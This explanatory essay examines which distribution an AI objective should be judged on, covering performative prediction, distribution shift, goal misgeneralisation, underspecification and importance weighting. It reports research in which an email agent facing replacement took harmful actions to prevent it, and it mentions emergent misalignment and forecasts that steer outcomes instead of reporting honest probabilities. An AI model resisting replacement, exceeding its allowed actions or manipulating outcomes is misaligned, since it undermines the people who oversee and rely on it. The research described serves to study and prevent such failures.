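# Choosing the distribution on which an AI objective is judged

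## What it means to judge an objective on a distribution

Developers train and compare AI systems using an objective, a number that measures how well a system has done. This is usually a loss for a system that predicts, where lower is better, and a reward for a system that acts, where higher is better. A loss or reward scores a single case, such as one forecast, diagnosis or game. Judging the system as a whole requires averaging over many cases, so someone has to decide which cases to include and how much each one counts. That means choosing a probability distribution, which gives every possible case a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The chosen distribution is the objective's *reference distribution*.

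An objective can be judged on the training data, on the cases the system handles in use, on the cases that arise because it is in use, or on the whole environment it will ever face. Often these distributions are similar enough that the choice doesn't matter. They differ when conditions change after training, and differ more when a system's outputs change its later inputs, as when drivers act on a traffic forecast. Two people who choose different distributions can then apply the same loss to the same two systems and disagree about which is better.

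### From one case to an average

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the standard definitions. A loss function takes a prediction and the true value and returns a number; a negative loss counts as a reward. A predictor's *risk* is its expected loss over a population. The book's first example is guessing the sex of abalone, a kind of sea snail, from the number of rings on their shells. If every wrong guess has a loss of one, the best rule is to guess "male" for snails with up to eight rings and "female" for those with nine or more. That cut-off depends on how many males and females in the population have each number of rings. In a population with many more males, the best cut-off would be higher, even though the loss for a wrong guess about any single snail would be the same.

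Changing the weights can also reverse the ranking of two systems, even if the systems themselves don't change. Suppose a fair-weather car detector recognises 99 per cent of cars in sunshine and 70 per cent in rain, while an all-weather detector recognises 95 and 90 per cent. If nine in ten pictures are sunny, the fair-weather detector averages 96.1 per cent and the all-weather detector 94.5. If half are sunny, the averages are 84.5 and 92.5 per cent. The all-weather detector has the higher average whenever fewer than five in six pictures are sunny.

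### The candidate distributions

The *training distribution* is the distribution that produced the data a system learned from. The *deployment distribution* is the distribution of cases it is used on. The two differ for a detector that learned from Californian photographs and runs on Norwegian roads.

Using a system changes the cases it faces, for many systems. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation service after a concert. The service predicts that a small country road is the fastest way home, many drivers take it, and the road jams. If the service had favoured the main road, the traffic would have been different. Because each possible version of the service produces its own set of cases, no single set can be used to check them all.

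The usual notation for this comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which founded the machine-learning study of predictions that influence what they predict. θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the *induced distribution*, the distribution of cases that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on its own D(θ). Records from a system already in use are a sample from that system's induced distribution. In general, such records give no information about how any other model would perform after deployment (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*).

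The widest candidate is the *true environment*, the world as it is, including every input the system will meet and how the world responds to its actions. It includes more than D(θ) because the world's response can also depend on what happened before. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that in the basic framework, deploying the same model always leads to the same distribution, whatever came before. But real drivers remember last week's jam, so they may respond differently to the same model. When a system acts over months and its early actions alter what is possible later, judging it on the true environment means judging the whole course of events that follows from its *policy*, the rule that determines what it does in each situation.

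### What shifts, and why

For a predictor, a case consists of an input x, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and an outcome y, the right answer. The distribution of cases has two parts, either of which can change: P(x), how often each input occurs, and P(y | x), how likely each outcome is given the input.

*Covariate shift* is a change in P(x), the distribution of inputs, while P(y | x), the distribution of outcomes for a given input, stays the same. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car detector that is trained only on pictures from sunny days and then used in rain and snow. What counts as a car has not changed. *Concept shift* is a change in P(y | x), as when a patient develops resistance to a drug and the same dose no longer has the same effect. The distinction matters for repairs because an old case is still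 a correct example under covariate shift, though its weight is wrong, while under concept shift the old answer itself may be wrong. Many authors use "concept drift" for any change in the distribution of cases.

Whether a change is covariate shift or concept shift can depend on which variables the records contain. Barboza and colleagues describe a treatment given mostly to severely ill patients, who recover less often. If the share of severe cases changes over the years, the recovery rate among treated patients can change too, even though the treatment works as well as before. This is covariate shift for a predictor that has severity among its inputs, but concept shift for one whose only input is the treatment.

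Shifts also differ in their cause, and some would happen whether or not anybody ran the system. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) mentions a crash predictor that was trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. Hospitals probably saw such a shift early in the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the University of Michigan paused alerts from a widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in April 2020, after nurses reported too many of them. The new mix of patients may have caused the extra alerts.

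Krueger and colleagues contrast this with auto-induced distributional shift, or *self-caused shift*, in which a system's outputs change the distribution of its inputs. In news recommendation, inflammatory articles may attract users with extreme views and drive moderate ones away, which changes P(x). A fake story can also make the same reader find such content more credible later, which changes P(y | x). *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives similar examples from medicine. A triage model may alter which patients arrive at a hospital, which is a covariate shift. A model that predicts readmission may prompt staff to follow up on a high-risk patient, who then stays well, so the patient's features no longer predict the outcome as they did before. Self-caused shift is not bad in itself. Krueger and colleagues note that a collision alarm that works well makes its own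 warnings come out false, because its purpose is to prevent the collisions it predicts.

Data alone may not show whether AI caused a shift in the distribution or something else did. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found that words typical of language models became moderately more common in unscripted spoken English after 2022, while comparable synonyms showed no significant trend. Whether people absorbed the words from AI or the language was moving that way anyway remains open. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) observe that ordinary drift detectors detect a change but don't identify its cause, and that both causes can operate at once. To test whether predictions are causing a shift, they replace the model's predictions for some incoming cases with an arbitrary pattern, in which one range of inputs gets the label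 1 and the next gets 0, and they swap the labels at set intervals. If inputs become more or less common in step with the labels they receive, the predictions are probably driving the shift. The method raised false alarms in up to 20 per cent of runs on simulated data where the predictions caused no shift, and it requires giving some real cases a deliberately meaningless prediction.

### The biased coin

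A small example by Perdomo and colleagues shows that the choice of distribution can turn a ranking upside down. Each case is the toss of a coin that carries a mark X, either +1 or −1, and lands on Y = 1 or Y = 0. A model sees the mark and forecasts the chance of a 1. Its forecast has the form 1/2 + θX, so one number, the slope θ, describes the whole model. The true chance is

P(Y = 1 | X) = 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X.

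Here μ is the coin's bias without any model, and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence on the coin. In *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2025) retell the story with loan applicants. Y = 1 means that the applicant repays, X is some feature of the applicant, and εθX represents how the lender's model changes applicants' behaviour. The frequency of each X stays fixed and only the outcomes respond, so this is an example of self-caused concept shift. The literature, including *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), calls this special case outcome performativity.

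The loss is squared error, the square of the gap between Y and the forecast. Suppose the coin's true slope is s, so that the chance of a 1 is 1/2 + sX. The average loss of a model with slope θ is then

(1/4 − s²) + (s − θ)².

The term 1/4 − s² is the variance of the toss, which no forecast can remove. It shrinks as the coin becomes more lopsided. The term (s − θ)² is the forecast's squared error about the chance. We now set μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2.

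Before deployment, no forecast influences the coin, so the true slope s is 0.2, and the model with the lowest loss on those data has θ = 0.2. Deploying that model raises the true slope to 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, so the model's θ is now too low.

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model beats it on the data its own deployment produces. The best slope on any given data is the true one, so a stable model must satisfy θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. In this example, a developer who kept retraining on fresh data would approach this value, going from 0.2 to 0.24 to 0.248.

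The *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest performative risk. Substituting s = μ + εθ into the loss gives 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 1/3.

| Model | Slope it forecasts | True slope after deployment | Loss on the old data | Loss on the data it induces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the old data | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.210 | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.2125 | 0.1875 |
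| Performative optimum | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.228 | 0.183 |

The optimum ranks last on the old data but first when each model is judged on the data it induces, and the model that was best before deployment then ranks last. Both columns use the same models and loss function.

The loss has two parts, the model's error about the true chance and the variance of the toss. The optimum has the lowest total loss because deploying it makes the coin more lopsided than either of the other models does, which reduces the variance to 0.1789, compared with 0.1924 under the old-data model and 0.1875 under the stable one. This outweighs the optimum's lower accuracy. Its error adds 0.0044 to its loss, while the old-data model's adds 0.0016 and the stable model's adds nothing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering the loss by changing the cases *steering*, and distinguish it from learning, which means predicting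 the given cases better.

Of the three models, only the stable one makes forecasts that match the frequencies they produce. For coins marked +1, it forecasts a 75 per cent chance of landing on 1, and 75 per cent of them do. The old-data model forecasts 70 per cent, but the frequency is 74 per cent. The optimum is overconfident for both kinds of coin. It forecasts 83.3 per cent for coins marked +1, where the frequency is 76.7 per cent, and 16.7 per cent for coins marked −1, where the frequency is 23.3 per cent. In the loan version, a lender who relied on the 83.3 per cent forecast would overestimate repayment by almost seven percentage points.

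Correcting the optimum's overconfidence would leave the developer with a higher loss after deployment. On the data that the optimum induces, a model with slope 0.267 would have a loss of 0.179, lower than the optimum's 0.183. But deploying that model would move the coin again, to a true slope of 0.253, and the model's loss would then be 0.186.

The mismatch extends beyond this coin. Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters who cannot influence the outcome get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that when forecasts do influence outcomes, for every strictly proper rule there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast differs from the probability it brings about. Under fairly mild conditions, the two almost never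 coincide. In the paper's simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common.

The direction of the influence determines which way the forecast errs. With ε = 0.2, the coin forecast is self-fulfilling, like a video recommendation that wins clicks because the platform displays the video prominently. With a negative ε it would be self-defeating, as traffic forecasts tend to be. At ε = −0.2, the stable slope would be 0.167, the optimum 0.143, and the true slope under the optimum 0.171. The optimum would be underconfident because a bolder forecast would push the coin towards even odds and make it harder to predict.

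The coin is a toy example, and an easy one because the developer knows ε exactly. Even so, the arithmetic doesn't determine which column should count, and there are six positions on that question. The most traditional is to score a system on the training distribution, using cases like those it learned from. A second is to score it on the deployment distribution, treating the cases met in use as given. Advocates of performative risk score each candidate on the cases that its own deployment brings about. The stability criterion requires only that no other model do better on the data the deployed model produces. The most demanding standard covers everything the system will ever meet in the true environment, including the world's response to its actions. For uses such as news recommendation, Krueger and colleagues would instead give a system credit for predicting its users well but none for changing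 them.

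## Judging on the training distribution

Developers judge a system on its training distribution by setting aside a random part of the data before training and measuring the system's error on that part afterwards. This error is called the *held-out error*. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this split into training and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

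The practical case for judging on the training distribution is strong, because a developer can draw as many cases from it as the budget allows before anyone uses the system. No other candidate distribution offers this, since deployment cases lie in the future and the cases that a system will bring about don't exist until it is running.

### What held-out error guarantees

Suppose that every loss lies between 0 and 1, as when a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer 0. Let R be a model's average loss on the whole training distribution, and R̂ its average loss on n held-out cases drawn independently from that distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits the chance that the two differ by t or more:

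P(|R̂ − R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

With n = 10,000 and t = 0.0136, the right-hand side is just under 0.05. So if a model gets 8 per cent of 10,000 held-out cases wrong, its error rate on the whole distribution is between about 6.6 and 9.4 per cent, with at least 95 per cent confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. We can use the inequality without understanding how the model works or knowing what the distribution looks like.

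The same 10,000 cases can also be used to compare many models. For a thousand models, all fixed before anyone looks at the test cases, the margin of error that covers all of them at once is 2.3 percentage points, up from 1.4 for a single model. Every model is tested on the same cases, which makes the comparison fair in a way that a comparison by performative risk cannot be. If researchers keep adjusting their models after seeing the test scores, this margin is no longer guaranteed. Hardt lists this kind of overfitting among the standard complaints about benchmarks.

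Language models are harder to compare because they learned from different data, so a shared benchmark is not a held-out sample from each model's own training distribution. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares how models rank on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems. The two rankings agreed much better after every model had practised the task, so some of the disagreement in ordinary testing came from unequal familiarity with it.

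The guarantee covers only an average, and only for future cases from the same distribution. Suppose one training case in a thousand is of an unusual type, and a model fails on every case of that type. These failures add 0.1 percentage points to its error rate, far less than the margin above. If the same type makes up a fifth of the cases in use, the failures add 20 points.

### Shah's proposal

In a 2020 online discussion, AI safety researchers disagreed about what makes an objective good, or *outer aligned*. Rohin Shah proposed that an objective is good if it rewards good behaviour on the training distribution. He treated good behaviour on the deployment distribution as a separate requirement, which he called robustness or *inner alignment*. John Wentworth and Evan Hubinger favoured definitions that also cover what a system encounters after training.

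Shah argued that his definition makes outer alignment a purely behavioural property, which is easier to check. A developer can look at what systems do on the training cases and see which behaviour earns the most reward. If the definition covered every possible situation, a developer defending an objective would have to argue about situations nobody has thought of yet. He preferred to put any demand about situations outside training into the second requirement.

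An example Shah used shows why the second requirement has to be worded carefully. A robot's reward function gives +100 for stepping into lava, but its training worlds contain no lava. The reward function meets the first requirement, since it encourages nothing bad in training. If the robot later walks into lava, it is still doing well by its reward function. This counts as a failure only because the second requirement is good behaviour in deployment, regardless of the reward function. Shah accepted that the second requirement is therefore the one that ultimately matters, and that the first is useful as a means of meeting it.

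### The coin at the end of the level

Experiments can partly show how much a good training score contributes to good behaviour later. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) report the best-known ones in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In all 100,000 computer-generated training levels, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, so running to the right earned the same reward as going for the coin.

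The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, a term they took from Shah, because the system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The coin still had some influence, since the agent missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

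The part of the system that chooses actions and the part that estimates future reward had learned different substitutes for the goal. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". But the estimates of future reward were highest at the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them.

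In another experiment, an agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze was given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines training as ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both on every training distribution. The paper proves that such training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong objective on other distributions. Whether it does depends on which objective the learning method favours.

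### Underspecification

Systems that only make predictions have the same problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models with equally good held-out error. One of its examples is a standard epidemic model, in which early case counts reveal only the growth rate of infections. That rate is the number of people each patient infects per day minus the reciprocal of the number of days a patient stays infectious.

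Suppose an epidemic's early growth rate is 0.2 per day. Each patient could be infecting 0.3 people a day for ten days (0.3 − 1/10 = 0.2), or 1.2 people a day for one day (1.2 − 1 = 0.2). Both versions fit the early data equally well, including any held out for testing. But 30 per cent of the population is ill at the peak in the first version, and only 1.5 per cent in the second.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences in neural networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On the ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the ordinary images was at best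 a weak guide to its rank on the pixelated ones, so choosing the copy with the lowest held-out error would have been close to picking one at random for use on pixelated images.

Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease showed similar variation when tested on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. In a language task, copies of one model had similar accuracy but differed widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations.

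### Language models that match in training

The models in those experiments are small by current standards, but recent work on larger ones has found the same thing. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition language model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, again changing only the seed. The six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by as much as 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The version that scored best on the audiobooks scored worst on Common Voice.

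Other researchers have produced such differences on purpose. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model on different documents, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents explained these preferences as a liking for affordable things, and the second's as a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

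In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a model that assigns ships to trade routes. Some copies first learned from documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and others from documents about dispatchers who obey a charter of seven rules. The researchers then fine-tuned all the copies on the same 8,192 examples, in which profit and the charter favoured the same ship. In tests where the two conflicted, the charter copies followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the profit copies chose profit 92 per cent of the time. The two experiments establish that models fine-tuned on identical data can later make different choices, but they don't measure how often models diverge by accident, because the copies had different training before fine-tuning.

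Models with equal training scores sometimes do behave alike on new cases, but a developer can't tell from the scores alone when to expect it. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models with different seeds grew more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. The convergence was weaker for rare words. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) examines models that behave badly in general after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. It varied the learning schedule to look for runs with a similar or lower training loss but better behaviour elsewhere, and found no strong examples.

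### Broader data or a second test

A defender of the training distribution can accept all these findings and still judge objectives on that distribution. On this view, the CoinRun agent failed because its training levels were too uniform, and the remedy is to vary them, which works surprisingly well. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), led by Shah, reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them throughout the level.

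A different kind of training can also help. Li and colleagues tested a model as a company's email agent, in situations where it learned that it might be replaced and had the chance to prevent this through harmful actions. Training the model on documents explaining the intended values, then fine-tuning it on simple conversations, cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 68 to 5 per cent, though none of the conversations resembled the test.

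But broader data help only if they vary the feature that matters, and someone has to know which feature that is. The CoinRun levels already differed in almost everything except the position of the coin. In the speech experiments, going from 100 to 460 hours of the same clean audiobooks made models trained with different seeds differ more in how unequally they performed across groups of speakers. Adding more varied recordings, for a total of 960 hours, reduced these differences but did not remove them.

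A few examples can also do harm. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 shipping examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the charter copy followed the charter 13 per cent of the time, down from 90 per cent. In ordinary conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a second test made up of chat questions would have missed the change. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the seven rules. The largest model learned those five fully but followed the other two 53 per cent of the time, although it had read about them in documents beforehand. Without having read the documents, it followed those two 19 per cent of the time.

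Even when the training data include cases that distinguish two goals, an average may give them too little weight. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that if such cases are rare enough, a system with the wrong goal can come close to the best possible average reward. The paper instead trains systems to minimise their worst expected *regret* across the training environments, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable result. In its experiments, this made goal misgeneralisation less common, though it still occurred. The method keeps the training cases but does not weight them by frequency, so it departs from judging on the training distribution.

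A second test is most compatible with judging on the training distribution when it only breaks ties between models with the same held-out error. D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests*, which check a model on specially chosen cases, and they suggest that the models which pass need not have worse held-out error. They also describe a case where the two measures conflict. A skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so the model with the lowest held-out error would use them. But the marks would not be there yet in a clinic that used the classifier to help make the diagnosis. A developer who prefers a model that ignores the marks, despite its higher held-out error, is no longer judging on the training distribution.

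The same conflict arises when deploying a model causes the shift. In the biased-coin example, the performative optimum would rank last on the old tosses no matter how many more of them the developer added.

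## Judging on the deployment distribution

The argument for judging a system on the deployment distribution is that its users care about the cases they will give it. A clinic cares about the skin cancer classifier's accuracy on ink-marked photographs only as evidence of its accuracy on unmarked ones. Training data are the cases somebody could collect, perhaps from a few willing hospitals, and advocates of this view see no reason why a system's score should depend on how often each kind of case appeared in them.

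This position assumes that the deployment distribution is the same whichever system the developer chooses. That is realistic for many uses. For example, a wildlife camera photographs the same animals whichever classifier later sorts the pictures. Every candidate is then tested on the same cases, so the comparison is as fair as one on held-out data. But developers have to choose a system before deployment, when they typically have many training cases with known answers, some deployment inputs without answers, and few or no deployment inputs with answers.

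### Reweighting the training cases

*Importance weighting* uses training cases to estimate an average over deployment. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in training, q(x) its probability in deployment, and L(x) a model's average loss on cases with that input. The model's average loss in deployment is the sum of q(x)L(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) gives

Σ q(x) L(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × L(x).

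The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution in which each loss is multiplied by a weight, q(x)/p(x). A developer can therefore multiply the loss on each held-out case by its weight and average the results to get an unbiased estimate of the loss in deployment.

The derivation needs two assumptions, which Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) set out in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* First, L(x) must be the same in training and deployment, which rules out concept shift. Second, every input that occurs in deployment must have some chance of occurring in training, because if p(x) is zero, there are no training cases to reweight. The weights are usually unknown, so developers have to estimate them by comparing training inputs with deployment inputs.

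Suppose two models handle both common and rare cases. In training, 90 per cent of cases are common, but in deployment only half are.

| | Error on common cases | Error on rare cases | Average in training (90/10) | Average in deployment (50/50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 16% |
| Model 2 | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Model 1 has the lower error rate on the training distribution but the higher one in deployment. The weight of a common case is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the weight of a rare case is 0.5/0.1 = 5. Applying these weights to Model 1's training error rates gives 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 30% = 16%, which is its error rate in deployment.

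The correction makes the estimate noisier, because a tenth of the cases now carry half of the total weight. A common rule of thumb estimates how many equally weighted cases would be as informative by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. For 1,000 training cases this is 1,000²/2,778, or about 360. For Model 1 the true figure is closer to 180, because most of its errors fall on the heavily weighted cases. If rare cases made up only 1 per cent of the training data, each would have a weight of 50, and the 1,000 cases would be as informative as about 40 equally weighted ones. A developer who could label a few hundred real deployment cases would get an equally precise estimate without relying on either assumption.

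One compromise is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1, which pulls extreme weights towards 1. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes this method, and *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) builds on it. With a power of one half, the weights in the example become 0.75 and 2.24, and the 1,000 cases give an effective sample size of 800. But the weighted average then describes a mixture with 25 per cent rare cases, and Model 1's error rate on that mixture is 9 per cent. Model 2 still ranks first, but this figure greatly understates Model 1's error rate in deployment.

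### When training needs the weights

A developer can also use the weights in training, so that the model fits deployment cases better. Whether this helps depends on whether the model can express the true function. Shimodaira (2000) proved in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* that if it cannot, then with enough data the best weights are the ratios q(x)/p(x). If it can, equal weights are best, and importance weights only add variance. For moderate amounts of data, the best weights lie between equal weights and the full ratios.

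Suppose, for example, that the right answer is always x² and a developer fits a straight line. Nearly all training inputs are 0 or 1, so the best line in training is close to y = x. Nearly all deployment inputs are 1 or 2, where the best line is close to y = 3x − 2. For an input of 2, the first line predicts 2, but the right answer is 4. Giving more weight to the few training cases with an input of 2 moves the fitted line towards the second one. If the developer fits a quadratic curve instead, y = x² is the best fit on both distributions, so reweighting the cases doesn't change it.

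In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) strengthened the second half of Shimodaira's result. They proved that when a model class with a fixed set of parameters contains the truth, no method can beat ordinary unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They also argue that this situation is becoming more common because today's large models can express almost anything. If so, developers could train on the data they have and ignore the shift.

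But a model that can express the truth may still fail to learn it. The main theorem by Ge and colleagues assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, although they also prove a version under a weaker condition. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that had almost the same held-out accuracy but differed on pixelated pictures, so the data did not determine a single best model. Even very flexible models can miss the truth, according to Gogolashvili and colleagues, for instance when the models can produce only smooth functions and the truth has jumps. They proved that weighting still matters in such cases for kernel ridge regression, one family of flexible models. The evidence for neural networks is mixed. They recount a 2019 experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting affected a deep network early in training, but the effect faded once the network separated the training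 examples correctly.

Shimodaira's result concerns how to fit a model, and comparing finished models still requires weights. The true function would rank first on any mixture of inputs, but Models 1 and 2 both make mistakes, and which is better depends on the mixture, even if a larger model could have avoided those mistakes.

### A bound on the error in deployment

Importance weighting fails if the right answers change or if deployment brings entirely new inputs. A bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, allows for both. It applies to classifiers that choose between two answers, such as a spam filter that learned from current users' email and now serves a new user. For every classifier h in a given class,

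deployment error of h ≤ training error of h + ½d + λ.

Here "training error" means the error rate on the whole training distribution. ½d measures how much the training and deployment inputs differ in ways relevant to this class of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some share of the training inputs and some share of the deployment inputs, and ½d is the largest difference between these two shares across all pairs. A developer can estimate it without knowing any right answers, by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. The harder the two sets are to tell apart, the smaller d is. With finite samples, the bound includes another term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

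The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on the training and deployment distributions that any single classifier in the class achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in the class does well on both, so good performance in training is no reason to expect it in deployment. For example, if the new user regards the emails everyone else wants to read as spam, λ is large even when the emails are identical.

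Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. In deployment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so the error of h is at most the error of h* plus their rate of disagreement. That rate is at most ½d higher than it was in training. In training, the two can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their training errors. Combining these inequalities proves the bound.

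The bound is less useful for choosing a model. Suppose Models 1 and 2 are the only candidates and never err on the same case. They disagree on 12.8 per cent of training cases and 24 per cent of deployment cases, so ½d is 11.2 points. Model 2 has the lower total error, which makes λ 16 points. The bound is then 32 per cent for Model 1 and 35.2 per cent for Model 2, while their true error rates in deployment are 16 and 8 per cent. Both bounds hold, but Model 2 has the higher bound even though it makes fewer errors in deployment. This happens whenever two models rank differently on training and deployment error, because d and λ are the same for every model in the class and only the training error differs.

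A developer also can't calculate λ without right answers from deployment. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it the term that cannot be estimated. It is zero if the right answers stay the same and the class can express them, as *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes, but unlabelled inputs can't confirm the first condition. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar limit for systems that output a set of plausible answers. Without an assumption that links training to deployment, a developer who collects more unlabelled inputs learns more precisely which inputs occur, but not which answers go with them.

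Even a few labelled deployment cases help. Ben-David and colleagues also studied training on a weighted combination of many old cases and a few new ones. The balance depends on how far apart the two distributions are and how many cases there are from each. In their experiments on classifying the sentiment of texts, an intermediate balance did better than using either set alone or weighting all cases equally.

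### Benchmarks of real shifts

Researchers have measured how much accuracy systems lose under shifts that arise in practice. The best-known collection for this is *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), which contains ten datasets. Each divides its cases by origin, such as the hospital that prepared a tissue slide or the camera that took a picture. For five of the datasets, the table gives the score from ordinary training and the best score from three methods designed to cope with shift.

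| Task and shift | Ordinary training, no shift | Ordinary training, shifted | Best special method, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Animals in photographs, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Toxic online comments, worst-served group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Land use in satellite images, later years and worst-served region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
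| Code completion, new repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |

Scores fell on all ten datasets. The special methods rarely helped, with the clear exception of the comments dataset, where they gave more weight to a minority group already in the training data. Importance weighting should work for this kind of shift, because the cases are familiar and only their frequencies differ. By contrast, a new hospital's slides may have no close counterpart in the training data.

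Part of a drop in performance on the deployment distribution may occur because the new cases are harder, not because of the shift. Koh and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to find heads of wheat in pictures of European fields and is then used on North American ones. Any system will do worse where wheat grows more densely. To separate the two causes, they trained a second model on a mixture that included North American pictures and tested both models on the same North American fields. The second model scored 63.3 and the original 49.6, so the 13.7-point gap came from the training data. For some of the other datasets, they had too few new cases to make this comparison.

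The benchmark also doesn't show how often distribution shifts reduce accuracy, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which accuracy dropped sharply. They left out a dataset of driving images on which changes in weather, time and place had little effect on how accurately models identified which objects were present.

Later work suggests that progress on such benchmarks has been smaller than reported. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that an earlier project, DomainBed, tested 14 methods under the same conditions and found that most of their reported gains came from inconsistent testing. Large pretrained models do well on several older benchmarks, but *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that these benchmarks have become too easy, possibly because the models saw similar pictures in pretraining.

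Text classifiers have the same trouble. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trained detectors of machine-written text on nine subject areas and tested them on a tenth. The detectors fell well short of their ordinary accuracy whichever area was left out. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tried seven standard remedies on classifiers that detect malicious prompts, including two ways of reweighting the training examples. The effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 percentage points to a gain of 0.7, against a gap of 8.4 points for one of the models. The paper's explanation is that the features that reveal a prompt's source overlap with those that reveal malice, so removing the source features also damages the malice features.

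A change in class frequencies may explain little of a classifier's decline on new data. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) describes a fake-news classifier whose positive calls were right 99 per cent of the time on familiar topics but only 70 per cent on new ones. Positive cases had also fallen from 46 to 12 per cent of articles, which makes false alarms a larger share of positive calls. But the paper's figures imply that this change alone would have lowered the 99 per cent only to about 96, so adjusting for the new class mix would have missed almost all of the drop. Most of the drop came from an increase in the share of negative articles wrongly flagged as positive, from about 0.6 to 5.5 per cent.

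### Predicting accuracy without deployment answers
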